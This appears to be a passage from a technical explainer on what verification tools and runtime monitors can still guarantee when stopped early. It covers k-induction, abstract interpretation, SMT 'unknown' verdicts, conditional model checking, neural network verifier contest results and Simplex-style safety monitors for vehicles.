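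Some properties need a larger $k$. Consider a system with states 0 to 4 that starts in state 0 and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. State 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 4, which is forbidden, but no state leads to 2. With $k = 1$, the inductive step fails because state 3 is allowed and the next state is forbidden. With $k = 2$, it fails because states 2 and 3 are both allowed and the sequence 2, 3 leads to 4. With $k = 3$, it succeeds because no sequence of three allowed states leads to 4.

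If the budget runs out after $k = 2$, the tool has proved only that the first two states are safe. The failed inductive steps start in states that the system never reaches, so they are not evidence of a violation. If state 2 could also lead back to itself, the step would fail for every $k$, even though the system would still be safe. CPAchecker reduces this problem by running a second analysis that looks for invariants, which are facts that hold in every reachable state, such as "the state is 0 or 1". It uses these invariants to rule out unreachable sequences.

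The inductive step can also finish before the base case. The tool has then proved that the system stays safe forever once it has been safe for $k$ states in a row. This is useful if somebody else checks the first $k$ states.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is one way to find invariants. It replaces exact values with sets that are easy to compute, such as intervals. Suppose the script has a counter $i$ that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 as long as it is less than 1,000. The requirement is that $i$ never exceeds 1,000, because that is the length of the list of files. The analysis works as follows:

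1. Start with the interval $[0, 0]$.
2. Apply one repetition of the loop to every value in the interval, and extend the interval to include the results. This gives $[0, 1]$.
3. Repeat step 2 until the interval stops growing.

When the interval stops growing, it contains the starting value, and one more repetition of the loop can't produce a value outside it, so no number of repetitions can. Here the analysis reaches $[0, 1000]$ after 1,000 rounds, and the property holds.

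If the budget runs out after three rounds, the interval is $[0, 3]$. Anyone who reads it as an invariant will wrongly conclude that the counter never exceeds 3. The interval is correct for the first three repetitions of the loop, so it supports the same kind of claim as bounded model checking. The interval itself doesn't show that it is unfinished, so the tool has to record whether the interval had stopped growing.

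Some loops would keep this process going forever, so tools use widening, which deliberately overshoots. The simplest kind, which *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) describes, discards any bound that has moved. The upper bound moved from 0 to 1, so the interval becomes $[0, \infty)$, and the next round adds nothing. An interval has only two bounds, so this can happen at most twice. A less drastic version tries a list of thresholds before discarding the bound. If 1,000 is on the list, the analysis goes from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 1000]$ and stops there.

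Widening gives a sound result, but $[0, \infty)$ is too large to prove that $i$ never exceeds 1,000. A second phase, narrowing, shrinks the interval by applying the loop to it again. Only values below 1,000 enter the loop body, so the results lie between 1 and 1,000. Including the starting value, 0, gives $[0, 1000]$, which proves the property. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* explains that Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical software, uses both phases.

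If the budget runs out during the first phase, the interval may miss values the counter can take. During the second phase, narrowing, the interval always contains all of those values, so stopping early may only leave it larger than necessary. Some tools rely on this. According to *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation* (2022), they stop the second phase after a fixed number of rounds instead of using a real narrowing method.

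Narrowing works only if the analysis is monotonic, as *Enforcing Termination of Interprocedural Analysis* (2016) states. This means that enlarging the interval going into a step never shrinks the one coming out. Here $F(X)$ is the interval that results from the starting value and one repetition of the loop on $X$, and $X$ is safe if $F(X)$ lies inside $X$. If $X$ is safe and $F$ is monotonic, $F(F(X))$ lies inside $F(X)$, so the smaller interval $F(X)$ is safe too. Without monotonicity, narrowing may discard values that the program can reach.

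Some newer analysers mix the two phases and start narrowing one loop while they are still widening another. Such analysers return a sound result "whenever they terminate", according to the same work. If a budget stops them halfway, one loop could have a finished interval while another's is still too small. The user then can't rely on any result that depends on the unfinished loop.

Neural network verifiers such as PyRAT also use abstract interpretation. A feed-forward network has no loops, so the analysis goes through the layers once and needs no widening. If it stops after layer 6 of 10, it has sound bounds for the first six layers but none for the output, which is where the requirement usually applies.

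### The solver verdict "unknown"

Bounded model checking and k-induction both leave the hard work to a solver, and the solver may have a time limit of its own. In simplified form, an SMT solver works like this:

1. Treat each basic condition in the formulas, such as $x \ge 0$, as a switch that is either true or false, and choose a setting for the switches.
2. Check whether any numbers fit that setting.
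3. If none do, record a lemma that rules out this setting and often many others, and choose a new one.
4. Return "sat" when some numbers fit, and "unsat" when no setting is left.

Suppose the solver looks for an $x$ between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ at which the first ReLU network has a margin of zero or less. It first tries $x \ge 0$, where the margin is $1 - x$. The margin is zero or less only if $x$ is at least 1, which is outside the range, so the solver records that $x$ must be negative. If the budget runs out now, the solver has proved as much as branch and bound had after the positive half, but the user sees only "unknown". SMT-LIB lets users ask for a proof only after "unsat", so the result for the positive half is usually lost.

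A solver that answers "unknown" has not shown that violations are impossible. *SMCHR* (2012) defines the answer as "merely the inability to prove unsatisfiability". It is easily misread as "no counterexample exists", because the solver searched for a counterexample and didn't return one.

A solver can return "unknown" with plenty of time left when formulas contain "for all". A rule such as "every file in the folder has an owner" covers an unlimited number of possible files, so solvers apply it only to terms that match a pattern, called a trigger. *Complete Trigger Selection in Satisfiability modulo first-order Theories* (2023) describes formulas that have a solution, but for which Z3, with another of its methods switched off, quickly halts and returns "unknown". It has generated enough cases to settle the question but cannot detect this. With a different choice of triggers, a solver returns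 "unknown" for formulas that contradict each other, because it never generates the case that would show the contradiction. If these formulas described violations, the system with a solution would be unsafe and the one with a contradiction would be safe, but the solver would return "unknown" for both.

Some methods can turn "unknown" into a definite answer. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (Reynolds, Tinelli and Barrett, 2017) describes a solver that searches for solutions with only finitely many objects. If such a solution has three files, the solver can check a rule about all files by checking three cases. This finds counterexamples that the usual method can't confirm.

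An "unknown" is also weak evidence that a question is hard. In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) study solvers that prove a formula quickly, then fail or time out after a change to the input that should make no difference. They trace many of these failures to how solvers limit their search. Solvers count how many applications of "for all" rules lie behind each term, and use this depth to keep the search manageable. They show that the depth can depend on the order in which the solver works. Their new way of counting reduced switching between "unsat" and "unknown" by 94 per cent on a set of queries known to be unstable. Until such fixes are common, rewording a query may be worth trying before raising the budget.

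An "unknown" verdict can also lead to a false report of a violation. After returning it, a solver may still respond to a request for a model, the list of values that would normally describe a violation. SMT-LIB requires these values to satisfy the formulas only if the verdict was "sat", so a program that prints them as a counterexample may report a violation that doesn't exist. Testing the values prevents this. In the ReLU example, one would run the network on the suggested $x$ and check whether the margin is negative. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* (2021) uses such models as a starting point and has a separate step that keeps wrong ones from causing false reports.

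Programmers can also make the third answer, "unknown", hard to overlook. In *Formulog* (2020), a language for writing program analyses, one command checks whether a formula has a solution and returns yes or no, but fails if the solver returns "unknown". Another command accepts a timeout and can return "none", so the programmer has to decide what to do. The right decision depends on the question. If an analysis gets "unknown" when it checks whether the script can ever take a certain path, dropping that path may cause it to miss a violation. It can keep the path at the risk of a false alarm, and its reports that the script is safe will still be sound.

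In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes mathematical certificates, and solvers get 30 seconds to check each condition that a certificate must meet. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model uses it for the next proposal. One solver, dReal, can also return "δ-sat", which means that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution. For example, it might find an $x$ with a margin below 0.01 when the question was whether the margin can be zero or less. This result neither confirms nor refutes the condition. *LLM2Cert* passes these cases and all timeouts to a second agent, which tries to prove the same statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program can check.

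### Reporting the condition

Beyer and colleagues proposed that every verifier should report what it has proved, however it stops. In conditional model checking, the verifier returns a condition under which the program meets its requirement. If the check finishes and the requirement holds, the condition is "true". If the check of the drive script stops early, the condition might be "the downloaded file has at most 20 lines", which the sandbox could check before running the script.

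The tool explores the program as follows:

1. Keep a list of states that it has reached but not yet examined. Each entry stands for a set of possible values at some line of the program.
2. Take an entry from the list, work out which states can follow it, and add any new ones to the list.
3. When the budget runs out, add an exclusion to the condition for every entry still on the list. If the entry stands for the values $e$ at line $l$, the exclusion is $(\text{line} = l) \Rightarrow \neg e$, which means that the program is never at line $l$ with those values.
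4. Return all the exclusions together as the condition.

The third step, writing the condition, takes time, so the tool must stop itself before something else stops it. Beyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of limit. A soft limit leaves the tool time to write the condition. With a hard limit, the operating system kills the tool and all its results are lost. In their experiments, some runs with a soft limit of 10 seconds took 14 seconds, because the limit didn't count the time spent starting the tool and reading the program. A gate with a fixed deadline has to allow for this extra time.

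The tool can also limit parts of the search. One example program has a loop that runs almost 10,000 times in one branch and a simple error in the other. An ordinary analysis may use up its budget in the loop and never reach the error. If the tool limits the repetitions and skips the rest of the loop, it finds the error almost at once. On six programs with known bugs, an ordinary analysis found nothing in three minutes, while the same analysis with a limit on path length or repetitions found each bug in 1.5 to 54 seconds. The limits differed from program to program, and Beyer and colleagues left choosing them automatically to future work, so a user who doesn't know where the bug is may need several attempts.

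The main benefit is that a second tool can check what the first one left unproved. In another example, one branch of a program counts to a million and checks the result, and the other multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the product is at least 5. An analysis based on linear arithmetic proves the first check but can't handle the multiplication, so it returns the condition that the product is at least 5 at that line. A second analysis, which tracks exact values, confirms that condition at once. It could not have proved the program safe on its own, because it would have had to go through the loop a million times.

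Beyer and colleagues tested this on 24 programs, with a limit of 15 minutes for each run. The analysis of exact values settled none, and a more powerful one based on logical formulas settled 3. Running the two in sequence without passing on the condition also settled 3. When the second analysis received the condition from the first, the combination settled 22, in about a fifth of the total time. The programs were a favourable choice, since the first analysis had left every one of them open and many were variants of the same design. The result shows that an unfinished analysis can greatly help a later one, but it doesn't predict the gain on other programs.

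Beyer and colleagues also point out that bounded model checking becomes sound once the tool states its bound as a condition. Stating less visible assumptions has the same effect. For example, many verifiers treat program variables as integers of any size, but variables in a running program can overflow. Even when such a verifier finishes, it proves the property only if no overflow occurs.

Current tools have only partly adopted the idea. CPAchecker writes a file of invariants for people and other tools to use, even when the verdict is "unknown". Baier and colleagues state that the invariants hold when the verdict is "true", but they do not claim this for "unknown". A tool that reads the file after an unfinished check should therefore prove the invariants before relying on them.

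The table lists what each method has established when it is stopped early. The last column gives the mistake that treating the unfinished result as final can cause.

| Method | Claim kept at the cut-off | Claim lost | Direction of possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | The property holds on every part with a positive bound, and the margin is nowhere below the lowest bound | The property on the parts still open | "Holds" may miss a violation, and "violated" may reject a safe network |
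| Bounded model checking | No violation within the last completed $k$ | Anything about longer runs | Missed violations |
| k-induction | No violation within the last completed base case | The property for runs of any length | Missed violations, or false alarms if a failed inductive step counts as a violation |
| Abstract interpretation, interval still growing | The interval covers the repetitions analysed so far | The interval as an invariant of the whole loop | Missed violations |
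| Abstract interpretation, during narrowing | The interval contains every reachable value, if the analysis is monotonic | A tighter interval that might have proved the property | False alarms |
| SMT solver returning "unknown" | None that the verdict states | Both "a violation exists" and "none exists" | Either, depending on how the caller reads it |
| Conditional model checking | The property holds as long as the reported condition does | The property outside the condition | Missed violations if somebody drops the condition |

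## How often do neural network verifiers run out of time?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives the most recent figures. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, returned a verdict that the organisers accepted on 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. They rejected one of its verdicts, and it gave no answer to the other 208 questions. Almost a third of the questions concern two tiny networks, and α,β-CROWN answered all of these. It answered 91 per cent of the rest. Of the 208 unanswered questions, 190 came from five sets about image classifiers.

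### What the contest rewards

Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours, so its proposer can, for example, choose six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap, at 11.5 and 15 hours. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The contest had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 regular and 6 extended in 2026, when 13 tools took part.

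Since a correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150 and "unknown" earns none, a tool whose answer is right with probability $p$ gains on average

$$10p - 150(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The penalty therefore discourages doubtful answers, but it doesn't require proof. A guess that is right 19 times out of 20 still pays.

Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they finish in time. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. α,β-CROWN got 100 on CIFAR100, a set of questions about image classifiers, even though it left a fifth of the questions unanswered, so the final scores don't show how much remains unsolved.

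The organisers usually don't know the right answers. A tool that returns "violated" must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They count an instance with a "holds" verdict as solved, without requiring a proof, unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

### Results on eight benchmarks

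The table shows the share of instances that the three highest-ranked tools solved, with benchmarks ordered by network size where it is known. The organisers rejected none of these tools' verdicts on these benchmarks, so the remaining instances are those the tools did not answer. Limits marked "average" are the total time for the benchmark divided by the number of instances.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
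|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 30 s, average | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
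| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 20 min, average | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classification) | not stated | 60 | 6 min, average | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on VGGNet16, the largest network, but left more than a third unanswered on the vision transformers (ViT), which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple ReLU networks do, and verifiers have to bound all of them. The properties being verified also differ, since some VGGNet16 instances allow a change to only one pixel, while the ViT instances allow a small change to every pixel.

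The selection of instances also makes the ViT result look worse. The proposers kept only hard instances by removing every one that a quick bounding method could prove and every one for which an attack found a counterexample.

The ACAS Xu benchmark, which uses the aircraft networks from *Reluplex*, shows how much verification algorithms have improved. The first verification runs on its properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the three leading tools each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them.

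SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, gives a rough idea of how much the long search contributes, because it does no branch and bound. It looks for a counterexample, computes bounds on the whole set, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. On ACAS Xu it solved 49.5 per cent of the instances, so about half needed a more powerful method. On CORA it solved 81.7 per cent, and the best tools reached only 84.4 per cent. A user with questions like those in CORA would gain little from complete verification within that time limit.

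Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers rejected none of its verdicts.

The table omits one result because it is hard to interpret. A tool called ACT returned "holds" on all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, did so on 123. The organisers accepted all 200 verdicts. But the benchmark's proposers had removed instances with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. On two other benchmarks, the organisers rejected ten of ACT's verdicts. ACT may have proved all 200 properties, or it may return "holds" too readily, and the contest results aren't enough to determine which.

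An instance that one verifier can't solve may be easy for another. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds on an instance that α,β-CROWN didn't solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found the same pattern in the 2022 contest, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other didn't. Someone who gets "unknown" from one tool might therefore do better to try a second tool for ten minutes than to run the first for ten minutes longer.

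### Timeouts alone

The contest results do not separate timeouts from other failures. The published running times show a dash for every unsolved instance, whether the tool ran out of time, crashed, stopped early without an answer or could not read the network. Some of these failures are unrelated to the budget. For example, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs.

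To prepare the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each run checked whether any small change to the image could alter its label. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out.

| Image set and largest change per colour value | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wide network |
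|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

All six networks had undergone certified training, which optimizes a network to have outputs that are easy to bound. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks, which are usually harder to verify.

Even a few per cent of timeouts can change which network looks more robust. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property, so a timeout counts as a failure. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, the standard network looks more robust, with a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent against 60.3 for the wide one. If every property that timed out were true, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 per cent, and the wide network would be ahead. These results therefore don't establish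 which network is more robust. Anyone who publishes certified accuracy should also give the timeout rate.

These 2,994 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of machine time without producing a verdict. In 2025, Kaulen and two co-authors published a method for ending a branch-and-bound run early when it is unlikely to finish. If a program could recognise every run that would time out after only 100 seconds, the 35 days would shrink to three and a half. Limiting all runs to 100 seconds would save at least as much time, but it would also lose verdicts, because each of the six networks had runs that succeeded only after 100 to 1,000 seconds. The method's value therefore depends on how well it distinguishes slow runs from those that would time out. Ending a run by mistake does little harm, because the run returns "unknown", which can't make a sound verifier unsound.

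### "Holds" without a proof

Some tools avoid the timeout by returning a verdict that rests on less than a proof. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box:

1. Run the network on inputs spread evenly over the stated set, and stop if one of them violates the property.
2. Take the inputs with the most extreme outputs and use optimisation methods to push those outputs further.
3. Return "holds" if the resulting range of outputs contains no violation.

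The range in step 3 is an under-approximation, since it includes only outputs near those the search has found. The method would miss a violation in a small region that the search did not reach. Das calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox and α,β-CROWN both solved all 60 instances of a benchmark about aircraft taxiing. On cGAN, which tests networks that generate images, the organisers accepted 19 of SobolBox's verdicts and rejected two, both on instances for which other tools had found counterexamples. SobolBox earned 190 points for the correct verdicts but lost 300 for the rejected ones, so it ended with a score of zero on that benchmark. About 90 per cent of its verdicts were correct, just under the 94 per cent at which guessing starts to gain points on average.

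NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees but scales better to large networks. Suppose someone runs a network on 999 random inputs and records the smallest margin, where a positive margin means the network meets the requirement. The chance that one more random input has a smaller margin is at most 1 in 1,000. NNV's method is more elaborate, but it gives the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't rule out violations that an attacker could search for.

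The contest puts all "holds" verdicts in one category and awards 10 points for each accepted one, whether it rests on a proof, a probability or a search that found nothing. A user who reads only the result can't tell which of these is behind it, though the difference matters a lot for a safety decision. The ranking also depends somewhat on the scoring scheme. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative under which NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions.

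### Wrong answers

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers wrongly return "holds". Members of the α,β-CROWN team construct its properties with hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks have trouble finding. Because the designers know these counterexamples exist, the benchmark can expose a false "holds" even when no tool finds the counterexample, which an ordinary benchmark can't do. In 2025 every instance had a known counterexample, so any "holds" pointed to a bug in the verifier. In 2026 only some instances had one.

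| Tool | Accepted verdicts | Rejected verdicts | No verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 7 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 0 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 39 | 210 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 8 | 25 | −930 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more instances than Vibecheck but scored lower, because one rejected verdict cost more than seven missing ones. This is how the scoring should work if the verdicts are to support safety decisions. PyRAT had no answer to 39 of the 60 instances, but the organisers accepted every answer that it did give.

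In the regular track, the organisers rejected 94 verdicts from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 955 from Agate, a new tool. These counts include "violated" verdicts with a missing or invalid counterexample, so they don't all reflect false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Still, a tool that is sound in theory can return wrong verdicts because of a programming error, and a larger budget doesn't prevent such errors.

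Differences in rounding between machines, unlike differences in speed, can change whether a counterexample is valid. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, and the result can depend on the software, the processor and the order of the operations. If a counterexample lies very close to the boundary, one machine may compute a margin just below zero and another a margin just above it, so the input violates the property only on the first machine.

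Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. This meant that one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input that violated only the relaxed version, and both could count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules:

- The input must lie exactly within the stated set.
- The organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software, on the processor of the machine type that the team chose.
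- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any "holds" verdict on that instance is wrong.
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but "holds" verdicts on that instance stand.

Under the last rule, opposite verdicts on the same instance can both earn 10 points. This seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances and returned "violated" on 16 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned "violated" on 17, so at least one instance must have received both verdicts. The organisers rejected neither. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Fixing which software is used makes the results reproducible within the contest, but a network on other hardware may behave differently at the boundary.

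### From the contest to other networks

The contest is good evidence about which tools are strong, but weaker evidence about how often a verifier will time out in use, because its instances aren't chosen at random. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen chose 18 of the 60 instances from those that had timed out at 1,000 seconds, so timeouts made up 30 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 5 per cent of all the runs. Other proposers leave out easy instances or transform old ones to make them harder.

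Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, including CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ViT. The benchmarks can still be fair, and other teams get a vote, but people tend to propose problems that their own methods can at least begin to handle. Some teams also adapt their tools to each benchmark, which an ordinary user with a new network can't easily do. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without such tuning.

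The contest's time limits have little to do with any application. ACAS Xu has a limit of 116 seconds per instance so that its 186 instances fit in six hours, and the CORA team chose a short limit to encourage fast verification. Somebody who certifies a network once, before it goes into an aircraft, could run a verifier for days on each property, so the share of instances solved in the contest would be too low an estimate for that use. It would be far too high for a monitor in flight, which might have only milliseconds.

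The contest networks differ from language models most in size. The biggest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The ViT networks have the same basic architecture as a language model but only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still gave no answer on 38.5 per cent of the ViT instances.

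The benchmark closest to language, safeNLP, leaves the language model out of the verification. One of its two networks is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that helps to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 before passing them to the classifier. The designers generate variants of a sentence, draw the smallest box around their 30 numbers, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and found 662 "violated", meaning that the classifier gets at least one point in the box wrong. A wrongly classified point, however, might not correspond to any sentence. A proof for one box covers any sentence whose numbers fall inside it, but another wording of the same question may fall outside.

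## What can a monitor guarantee when it must answer before a deadline?

The verifiers in the neural network contest typically had between 20 seconds and 20 minutes for each question. A monitor for a car that picks a new steering angle 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds, because a warning is useless after the car has turned. Monitors for learned controllers in vehicles, aircraft and robots therefore follow only the current run, and those that predict usually look only a short way ahead.

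### Unsettled runs and unfinished computations

A monitor with a deadline can return "unknown" either because the run so far doesn't settle the requirement or because the monitor ran out of time to compute the answer. Suppose a delivery robot must eventually reach its charging station and hasn't yet. A faster processor wouldn't help, because the robot could still get there later. But if the monitor runs out of time while working out whether the robot's next move could hit a shelf, more computation would have produced an answer. The robot can usually carry on while a run is unsettled, but when a computation is unfinished, the monitor must either fail open or fail closed.

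Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define which verdict a finite record $u$ of a run supports for a requirement $\varphi$:

- "Holds" if every infinite continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$.
- "Violated" if no continuation does.
- "Unknown" if some continuations satisfy $\varphi$ and others don't.

A monitor might check that a car does not move until its self-test has finished. If the car moves first, the verdict is "violated", whatever happens later. If the self-test finishes first, the verdict is "holds". Until either happens, the verdict is "unknown". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to count this period as a success or a failure, which Bauer and colleagues consider misleading.

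This kind of monitor checks a requirement written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Before the system starts, a program turns the requirement into a table of states. During the run, the monitor looks up its next state and verdict after each event, which takes almost no time. If it returns "unknown", that is nearly always because the events so far don't settle whether the run meets the requirement.

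It also gives each verdict at the earliest event that justifies it. Some other monitors are slower because they depend on how the requirement is worded. "Always $p$" means the same as "always $p$, or else a contradiction holds at the next step", since a contradiction never holds. But Bauer and colleagues show that a monitor that looks for a violation in the wording of the formula reports it one event later for the longer version. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with 20 events a second, that delay is one metre of road. If the longer version has "eventually" instead of "at the next step", this monitor never reports the violation.

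### Which requirements a monitor can settle

| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave the lane | Yes | No |
| Eventually reach the charging station | No | Yes |
| Don't move until the self-test has finished | Yes | Yes |
| Visit the charging station again and again, forever | No | No |

No finite record can settle the last requirement, because the robot could always start or stop visiting the station later. Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of "holds" or "violated". A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly records. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are all requirements that can always be confirmed from a finite record when a run meets them.

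Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so a monitor can still return "unknown" forever for a monitorable requirement. In an example adapted from Bauer and colleagues, a car must either stay in its lane forever, or eventually park and keep to the lane or hard shoulder until then. A car that drives in its lane forever complies, and one that drives on the shoulder forever doesn't. The monitor returns "unknown" after every event in both cases, because either car could still comply by parking or violate the requirement by leaving the road.

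*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) criticises three-valued monitoring for returning "unknown" on so many useful requirements. If every request must eventually get a response, the verdict is "unknown" whether the system has answered all of its requests or none. One remedy is to put a deadline into the requirement. "The brakes respond within 0.2 seconds of every command" is a safety property, because 0.2 seconds without a response after a command refutes it. Bauer and colleagues extend their method to a timed logic that can express such deadlines.

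For a requirement such as "the car never collides", a monitor can't report a violation until a collision happens. To prevent the collision, it has to check a stricter requirement, that the car can still avoid colliding. This requires a prediction, which the monitor may not finish computing before its deadline.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such predictive monitors is the Simplex architecture. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for learned controllers that nobody can fully verify. The learned controller may act only while certain safety conditions hold.

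The monitor must be able to identify the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. From any of them, the fallback keeps the system within its safety limits and within the recoverable set. For a car approaching a wall, the fallback could be full braking, and the recoverable states are those in which the distance to the wall is longer than the braking distance. A car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s has not yet crashed, but its state is not recoverable.

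In each control period, the system does the following:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor computes where the system could be by the time the next decision takes effect, if it carries out this command.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
4. The fallback stays in charge until the monitor has good reason to hand control back, for example after a series of safe proposals.

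This gives a guarantee that holds indefinitely, although the monitor checks only a fraction of a second ahead. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the command, the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next decision, so the fallback can take over then. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback takes over now and keeps the system in a recoverable state. The same argument applies at every later decision.

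The monitor can also use a safety margin instead of a prediction. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change times the length of a time step. The fallback takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. This needs little computation, but it assumes the worst possible command in every period, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

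### The timing condition

The argument for Simplex assumes that the fallback takes over while the state is still recoverable. That is true if

$$T_{\text{period}} + T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{switch}} < T_{\text{exit}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{period}}$ is the time between two checks, $T_{\text{compute}}$ is the longest time a check can take, and $T_{\text{switch}}$ is the delay before the fallback has any effect. $T_{\text{exit}}$ is the shortest time in which the system could leave the recoverable set. The full period counts because a danger may appear just after a sensor reading and go unnoticed until the next one.

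For a car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, this means that the distance to an obstacle must be more than

$$d = v\,(T_{\text{period}} + T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{switch}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, checks every 0.1 seconds, needs 0.05 seconds for each check and brakes at 6 m/s², with no switching delay. It travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and 33.3 metres while braking, 36.3 metres in all. If the monitor misses two deadlines and the car carries on, it travels at full speed for another 0.2 seconds, which adds 4 metres and brings the total to 40.3 metres.

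Suppose the obstacle is 40 metres away. The car leaves the recoverable set when the distance falls to 33.3 metres, which happens after 0.33 seconds. A monitor that meets its deadlines applies the brakes after 0.15 seconds. If it misses two deadlines, braking starts after 0.35 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The same would happen if the monitor met every deadline but the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond.

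The car needs the extra 4 metres because it carries on without a verdict, which is called failing open. A simple timer can avoid this by starting the brakes whenever the monitor hasn't returned "safe" by its deadline. The car then needs 36.3 metres however late the monitor is. However, a slow computation can make the car brake on an empty road, and hard braking in traffic has risks of its own. The timer must also ignore late verdicts, because a "safe" that arrives 0.2 seconds after the deadline describes a position 4 metres behind the car, unless the prediction allowed for the delay.

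The calculation also assumes a constant speed until the brakes engage. An untrusted controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during the 0.15 seconds. The car would then start braking at 20.45 m/s and need 37.9 metres. The monitor therefore has to assume the worst command the controller could give, or predict the effect of the actual one.

An aircraft cannot brake to a stop in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre it can keep flying, such as circling at a safe height. A state is recoverable only if the aircraft can get into that manoeuvre from it.

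### Predicting until the deadline

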